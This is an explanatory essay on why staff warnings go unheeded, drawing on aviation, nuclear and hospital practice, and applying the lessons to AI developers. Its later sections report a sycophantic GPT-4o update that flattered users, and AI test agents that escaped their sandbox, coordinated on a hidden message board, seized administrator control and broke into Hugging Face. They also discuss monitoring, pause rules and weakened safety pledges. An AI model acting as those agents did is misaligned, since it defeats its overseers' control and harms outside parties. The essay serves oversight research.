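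*‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* (Guraya, Ennab and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviews of this field keep finding gains that are modest, uneven and hard to sustain. Speaking up may still be slowly becoming more common. AACN's *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports that 32% of more than 3,500 American clinicians and administrators surveyed said they spoke up when they saw colleagues doing something potentially harmful, compared with 10% in a 2005 survey. Both figures are self-reported, and a company that sells communication courses co-sponsored both surveys.

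### Cockpits and debriefs

Airlines started earlier. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other two members of the flight crew had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him act, and ten people died. Airlines responded to this and other accidents with **crew resource management**, which teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them.

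Crew resource management training is the most admired programme of its kind. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of it in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed how they worked together. They could not establish that it had made flying safer. Airline accidents were already rare, and aircraft, air traffic control and pilot training were all improving at the same time.

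The numbers are better for **debriefs**, in which a team reviews a recent task and discusses what to do differently. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, which means the average person or team that held a debrief did better than about 75% of those that did not. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur pooled 61 studies in 2021 and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

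These are big effects for something that takes an hour. But much of the research took place in training exercises, where a team repeats a similar task and can apply the lesson straight away. A company that releases a major product twice a year gets much less practice. The research also measured how well people did the task, not whether they would tell a manager something unwelcome.

The leader's behaviour seems to matter. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study of anaesthesia teams in which people felt less safe when the person running the debrief judged performance negatively. A leader could instead start by asking what surprised people, and could also hold debriefs after successes, because near misses go undiscussed when a team talks only about failures.

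### When speaking up changes nothing

All this training assumes that people need courage or the right words, but some people have both and stay silent because they have concluded that speaking up is pointless. Guraya and colleagues, who interviewed 17 healthcare professionals in Dubai, note that people who feel safe may still stay silent if speaking up seems useless, and that people may speak up despite the danger if they feel responsible.

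People can stay silent about problems even when they have little to fear from reporting them. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied 26 nurses in nine hospitals, all recommended for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into roughly one problem an hour, such as missing supplies or medication. In 93% of cases they worked around the problem, sometimes by taking what they needed from the next unit. Tucker and Edmondson counted telling anyone even remotely able to fix the cause as a deeper response, and the nurses did this only 7% of the time. They had no time to do more, and thought it rude to bother busy colleagues.

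Managers can make matters worse by asking for concerns and then ignoring them. A study of seven hospitals, *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, concluded that hospitals encouraged staff to speak up about unprofessional behaviour but disempowered them by failing to act. Some managers also react badly when staff do speak up. *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* cites research in which managers saw employees who challenged them as more threatening and less loyal than supportive employees.

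None of these studies randomly assigned some managers to act on concerns and others to ignore them, so nobody knows how large the effect is. Successful programmes also tend to combine several measures. One hospital department introduced crew resource training together with its own incident-reporting system, weekly meetings and quick feedback, and its leaders asked what had happened instead of who had done it. *Improving Incident Reporting in a Hospital-Based Radiation Oncology Department* reports that staff became more comfortable reporting incidents. Either the training or the feedback might have achieved little without the other.

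Still, an invitation to speak probably does little by itself when people have seen earlier concerns ignored. An organization can easily check for this by counting how many of the last 50 concerns staff raised got an answer with reasons, and how many changed a plan. If none did, staff who think speaking up is pointless are right, and a course in assertiveness would not change that.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

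In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports, and the **Aviation Safety Reporting System** opened in 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

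A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report that includes their name and contact details. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter with questions, which they can do because the system is confidential rather than anonymous. They then return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, with a stamp to prove the date, and remove identifying details from the report before it enters a public database. If the analysts see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

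The protection has two parts. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
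- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it that day. In most workplaces, an employee who makes a mistake is safer keeping quiet and hoping nobody notices. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that lasting records that name individuals can discourage the honesty the records depend on. They have no data on this, but NASA's analysts solve the problem by removing the names.

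The system's reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and the prospect of immunity attracts some kinds of report more than others. The system is also hard to copy inside one company. Removing a name hides a reporter among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if only four people ran a particular test on an AI model, everyone will know who complained about it. Several AI developers could share a system run by an outside body, which would make reporters harder to identify because they would belong to a larger group.

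### Formal disagreement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Sometimes an employee has already spoken and managers have said no. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a procedure for this called the Differing Professional Opinions process. It works roughly as follows:

1. The employee first tries to settle the disagreement informally with managers.
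2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, why it is wrong and what could happen as a result.
3. A senior manager appoints a panel of three, one of them from names the employee suggests. The panel members should know the subject and, ideally, work outside the employee's chain of command.
4. The panel investigates and reports to the senior manager, who decides.
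5. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to a more senior official.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends the NRC's process as a model for a possible US government AI project. She distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that have to resolve it, and puts the NRC's in the second group. Staff have less reason to think reporting a concern is futile when somebody has to investigate and answer it. NASA's dissent procedure also takes objections to a higher level, but a panel like the NRC's has time to examine the evidence itself.

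An NRC employee who is afraid to dissent openly can stay anonymous by sending a surrogate to argue the case. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear has often deterred people from using government dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. It is unclear whether American whistleblower law protects people who use these channels.

Employees who file a differing opinion may get an answer without changing the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that vital equipment could survive the stronger earthquakes that newly studied faults might cause. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014. This one case can't show whether the process is fair, since the panel may well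 have been right. A better test would measure how often the process changed decisions across many cases, and what happened to the careers of the people who used it.

The process can be slow. In this case it took more than a year, and the plant kept running throughout. An AI developer that decides on a release in a few weeks would ship the model long before a panel reported. Unless an objection can delay the release, the company is making the objector prove the concern without allowing enough time to do it.

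Toyota has a much faster method. Anyone on its production lines can pull a cord if they suspect a problem with quality or safety, and the line stops while people deal with it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system for AI training, in which any member of the technical staff could halt a run at once, but a pause of more than an hour would need approval from increasingly senior people the longer it lasted. She acknowledges that someone could use this power to sabotage the project, though the approval requirement would limit the damage.

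## Warnings that did not stop work at OpenAI

OpenAI has described two occasions when its staff noticed something wrong and the work went ahead. In April 2025, it released an update to ChatGPT that some of its testers had doubts about. In the summer of 2026, it kept running a security test after staff saw signs that the AI agents taking it were breaking the test's rules. OpenAI wrote both accounts after things had gone wrong, and it explains the first decision much better than the second.

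### An update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The new version was **sycophantic**: it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

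OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an **A/B test**, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and some said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

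OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good results, and it chose to launch. The testers had spoken up and the decision-makers had heard them, so this was not organizational silence. Like Roger Boisjoly on the night before the Challenger launch, the testers could not put a number on their concern. Boisjoly had a specific argument, that cold would impair the seals, and evidence from an earlier cold launch, but he could not quantify the risk for people who expected a number. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release review included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to set against the good ones.

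The A/B test also shared a weakness with the model's training. OpenAI had trained this update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it then judged the A/B test partly by the same kind of ratings. The good test result was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. More users would not have fixed this. If 70% of users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering model will win a test with a thousand users, and a test with a million will only make that result more statistically certain.

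The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not reported how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If every new version feels slightly off to people who are used to the old one, that feeling is a poor warning. Still, OpenAI could have delayed the launch a few days and asked the testers to find the conversations that bothered them, which might have shown what to measure.

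The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI also changed its release reviews so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B tests look good, and said it would add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes give testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not say how strong those doubts must be to stop a launch. The best evidence of change would be a list of later launches that testers had delayed. The new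 rules were also about releases, and OpenAI never meant to release the model in the next episode.

### Eight weeks from the first observation to the alarm

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

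| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
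| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, then rebuilt it with tighter controls |
| 7 July | No new finding | They restarted the security tests |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but by the end of 8 July, the day after the restart, the agents had reached the internet again and started a new one. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

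Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames the delay on inadequate monitoring.

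OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, called it "unprecedented" and did not mention the earlier signals. It described its findings as preliminary, and the announcement's writers may not have known what happened in late May. Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the incident came without warning.

### "Could have" or "should have"

On 26 August, OpenAI published the technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that the same signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

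"Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" is an admission that OpenAI fell short of a standard. According to the post, weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Both documents include the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which weakens the admission because nobody needed hindsight to act on signals that should have prompted a response at the time.

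The milder version got much of the attention, and both Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini quoted it. Caution can't fully explain the difference in wording, because OpenAI published the franker version on the same day. OpenAI did have reasons to be careful, since outside lawyers were helping with its response and Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week.

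Neither version claims that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI responded on 5 July, before the break-in, but did not prevent it. If staff had made the same repairs on 27 June and restarted two days later, the agents might have found another way out too. An earlier response would have had a better chance if the people in charge had known what the agents were doing.

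### Why the test kept running

Some evidence suggests normalization of deviance. In ExploitGym, models try to break into software, so responders would have expected suspicious activity and could have taken the June alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI's staff were also used to **reward hacking**, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI calls this a common problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. People who have fixed many such cases could easily see the next one as just another repair job, as NASA's managers did with foam.

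OpenAI also found in its investigation that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model. Knowing about this trend before the test would have been useful. NASA had a similar gap before the Columbia accident.

But the cycle Vaughan described includes a formal review in which people accept the risk and, over time, move the limit. OpenAI's account contains no such review of what the team saw in late May, and the whole episode lasted about eight weeks. On 5 July, staff took the damaged service offline the same day, so they did not think it was normal for agents to have administrator-level control. The case for normalization would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that staff had closed a series of similar alerts as harmless.

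Structural secrecy fits the restart on 7 July better. One team knew that OpenAI's models were reaching the internet, although The Next Web wrote more broadly that OpenAI "knew in late May". The responders on 27 June also knew about the message board, but the leaders on 5 July did not. OpenAI acknowledges that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Notes left by one agent for another are both a security problem and a problem with how the model behaves. A security team can repair the service that held the notes without asking why the agents were writing them.

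Structural secrecy may not explain what happened in late May either, because OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone what it saw. If it did, and nobody replied, the problem was more that reporting had no effect than that information was lost. Structural secrecy also cannot explain the decision on 27 June, because the responders had already connected the alert, the test and the message board.

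It may have been unclear who had the authority to stop the run, which could help explain that decision. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required, which suggests that someone else had the final say. OpenAI has not said who that was, or whether they heard the advice. In its post, OpenAI promises clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear. This evidence is only indirect, because after a public failure a company may also fix things that did not contribute to it.

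If OpenAI has summarized the advice accurately, the staff answered the question of whether they had to stop, which put the burden of proof on stopping. They might have answered differently if someone had asked them to show that it was safe to continue.

OpenAI's account puts more weight on the incident's novelty. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. An engineer on call in June had no earlier disaster to compare with the alert, and even a careful engineer might have let the run continue.

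Novelty is a good reason for not having predicted a break-in at Hugging Face, but a weaker one for continuing the test. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had twice seen agents communicating where they should not, and had seen some reach the internet. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes similar behaviour in June, when agents posted on a public wiki about getting around their restrictions. OpenAI later acknowledged this and called it misalignment, but that doesn't prove anyone at the company knew at the time.

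The message board was also a reason to stop, apart from any danger. OpenAI meant the agents to work independently so that it could measure what they could do. Once they were sharing discoveries, the results no longer measured that. A rule to stop whenever a test condition fails would have required stopping here, even if no one had imagined an attack.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. Expecting odd behaviour from a hacking test and being unsure who could stop it both help explain what happened on 27 June, while structural secrecy best explains the restart. Novelty probably made every signal harder to interpret.

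OpenAI was able to stop work because of a warning, at least when it recognized the failures involved. It paused access to its model for long-running tasks after the failures in internal use, and described that pause on 20 July, the same day it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the company for taking the model offline while it built new safeguards.

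### What the record doesn't show about the staff

OpenAI's post quotes the agents' private reasoning at length. In one excerpt, an agent considers whether attacking Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized" and carries on. OpenAI has published no comparable record of the reasoning of the staff who advised on 27 June that the run could continue.

We therefore don't know whether anyone disagreed with that advice, how likely they thought an escape was, or how many other alerts they had dealt with that week. If the monitoring tool produced two serious alerts a month, it was careless not to follow one up, but if it produced 200, even a conscientious team would have left some unchecked. We also don't know whether anyone felt pressure to finish the tests or mentioned competition with other developers. Forlini points out that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents.

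Without this information, nobody can say whether the staff were afraid, misjudged each other's views or sincerely thought the run was safe. A private survey could have separated these possibilities, but only if it had taken place in June. Later sources can't settle the question. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and the petition that OpenAI researchers signed is about slowing progress across the industry. In October, three former employees said OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, which the company denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Even if they are right, their firings don't show that the on-call staff were afraid in June.

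### Pause unless the alert is false

OpenAI's most interesting reform is a time limit on investigating serious alerts. Its monitoring system now examines agents' actions and their **chain of thought**, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims for the system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts, such as those about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) first set out this rule on 18 August.

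Under the rule, OpenAI expects a run to pause after a severe alert unless the people who want to continue can show that the alert is false. Without the rule, people who wanted to stop a run had to give a good reason, so runs continued when the evidence was unclear. The responders on 27 June had found real agents using a real message board, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. If it had counted as severe, OpenAI would have expected them to pause even if they thought the activity was harmless.

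This approach usually has the lower expected cost. A pause is worthwhile when the probability of real trouble, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the cost of pausing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $200,000 and an escape would do $100 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that the alert is real. An on-call team that waits until trouble seems more likely than not is acting as if an escape would cost only twice as much as a pause.

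Several things could still weaken the rule, most obviously the severity rating. Staff could have rated the June alert, which was about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own research network, below the level that triggers a pause. NASA's reviewers could lower a problem's official severity without fixing it, and a busy AI developer could do the same with alerts. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents. A written list would leave less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

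Frequent false alarms would pressure responders to clear alerts quickly. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the team re-examine a random sample of the alerts they dismissed as false. It would be a bad sign if responders were dismissing a larger share of alerts while spending less time on each one.

The monitoring system also has to detect the problem first. OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs, but not in the evaluations where the break-in began. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the next incident will be a harder test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that a chain of thought doesn't always reveal a model's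 real motives. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide them.

According to OpenAI's account, people noticed the trouble in late May, so staff observations matter as much as alarms. OpenAI's new procedures are supposed to cover employees' concerns too, but the 30-minute deadline starts when the monitoring system pages someone. An employee who sees something odd still has to decide to report it.

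The rule also does not cover restarts, and the decision to restart on 7 July may have been the most important of all. Staff had repaired one route the agents had used, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. A restart rule with the same burden of proof would have required them to explain what the agents had been doing, and why the agents would not do it again, before the tests could resume. OpenAI has promised to define who can approve a restart, and it would help to define what evidence that person needs.

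### The pauses that followed

OpenAI took much longer to resume work after the break-in than after the outage. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company looked for more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Monitoring also uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work it covers.

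OpenAI gave up a lot to take these measures, which makes them more convincing than a promise to be careful. But it took them after a very public failure, when pausing was easier to justify, so they don't show how OpenAI would respond to an odd result that only its staff knew about.

A second incident tested the new approach on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had prepared a **safety case**, a written argument with evidence that its training was safe enough to go ahead. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, OpenAI had assumed in the safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most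 capable models, and their use with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted until 1 October. In July, the company had restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The agent in September appears to have done far less, but OpenAI stopped for much longer. The safety case probably helped, because one of its written assumptions had turned out to be false, so nobody had to argue that the escape was serious. But OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny from regulators and reporters by then, and a single comparison can't separate the two effects.

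TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed during the incident. Clear authority to stop a run is little use if the equipment doesn't work, so a developer should test its means of stopping a run as often as it tests its alarms. OpenAI said in November that a central system could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

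Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company went further in October and ended internet access for frontier models during training. A ban is simpler than asking on-call staff to judge each case. But the agent in September was already supposed to be using an offline copy of the web, so the ban's effectiveness will depend on the controls that enforce it.

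## Rewritten safety commitments: drift or learning

OpenAI's staff had hours or days to interpret each warning, whereas companies rewrite their safety frameworks over years, with time to think about every change. The old wording also remains available for comparison. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic initially promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but eventually said it could not make that promise alone.

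### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. The more harm a model could do, the stricter the safeguards it needed. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling", delay releases, or both. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

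Anthropic wrote in a footnote that competitors' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" these rules and called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

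Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) begins by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The 2025 version repeats the sentence, but the exception to the commitment had grown by then. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

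Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

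Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place. It also added a nonbinding public list of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months that covers some models used only inside the company. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The burden of proof has therefore changed since 2023, when missing evidence about safeguards was a reason to stop,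 because the company is now free to continue if it lacks evidence about its rivals.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected dangerous abilities to arrive at a recognizable moment, when it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

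Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and said that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had called its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible", and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The old policy may even have made risk assessment less honest. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the policy had put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure is plausible, because most staff would rather not see a test result that could stop the whole company. Removing the consequence was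 one remedy, but Anthropic could instead have kept it and let someone with no stake in the answer judge the results.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming hard and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could double the pace of AI progress.

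Changing a limit just as results approach it is one of the warning signs from NASA's history. But here, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

### What the critics say

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, thinks the rewrite was predictable. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued that companies would discard such policies once keeping them became inconvenient. Gallagher also criticizes Anthropic for writing a separate, thinner document shortly before a Californian law began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic wrote it to satisfy the law, so the promise to pause stayed in the voluntary policy, where it had no legal force.

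Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

They still saw a real loss. A pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, because Anthropic would have given up so much by pausing. A report that finds high risk but justifies a release anyway will not cause the same alarm. They also blamed Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and the company's statement to the British government supports that criticism.

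The harshest criticism came from *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. It accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warned that such AI could escape human control. It also said that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and was "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

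Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition. They include Nate Soares, who wants AI development halted, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns to speed it up under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also highlights Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. People who disagree about so much else may have signed for quite different reasons.

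It is fair to say that Anthropic "weakened" its promise to pause, but it did not do so "quietly" in February 2026, when it announced the change and explained it at length. "Quietly" better fits a May 2025 revision, in which Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, though even that change appeared in the public list of changes. The statement is only a paragraph long and offers no evidence about how Anthropic made its decisions, so it does little to show whether the changes came from drift or deliberate choice.

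### Rules that stayed the same but did not apply

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to disclose the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic already had an exception for competitors by then, so both companies had one before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

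OpenAI's most contentious case was about how to interpret a commitment it had not rewritten. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear.

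Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it could have followed its practice of assuming that a model has reached a threshold when it can't rule this out. If OpenAI had applied that practice to long periods of independent work, it would have had to put the safeguards in place. Under its reading, it could instead do without them because it had no test.

Google's case, also from February 2026, was about whether it had to repeat its safety tests. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". It then released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson then added that Google had done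 further tests and that the model had passed them.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later and published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven. If Google did run the further tests, its main failing was not publishing them. Still, a score nearly three times as high almost certainly counts as a material increase.

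Even a rule with a precise number can lead to this kind of dispute. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

None of these decisions appear in the text of these frameworks, yet repeated narrow readings of a rule can weaken it as much as an amendment. A company that wants to detect its own drift should therefore record each time it decides that a rule does not apply, and why.

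### Four ways an AI developer could drift

Barkett and colleagues derive four mechanisms of normalized deviance from the Challenger launch and two other disasters, then look for each at AI developers.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Boeing chose to modify its old 737 because Airbus was gaining ground and a new aircraft would have taken longer to build. It added software to compensate for the larger engines, then gave that software increasing authority over the aircraft, judging each change acceptable. Two crashes followed. AI developers face similar pressure from competition with one another and from the rivalry between the United States and China.

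**False assurance from prior success** means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm, a developer may conclude that both the model and the tests were good, and then hold the next model to a lower standard.

Structural secrecy contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had long dealt with small faults informally, so the people who could have changed the procedures never learned how far operators had departed from them. At an AI developer, safety researchers, product teams and executives may likewise know different things.

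Independent oversight eroded most clearly at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator that was supposed to check the company. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The disputes at OpenAI and Google are examples, because nobody outside either company could settle them before release.

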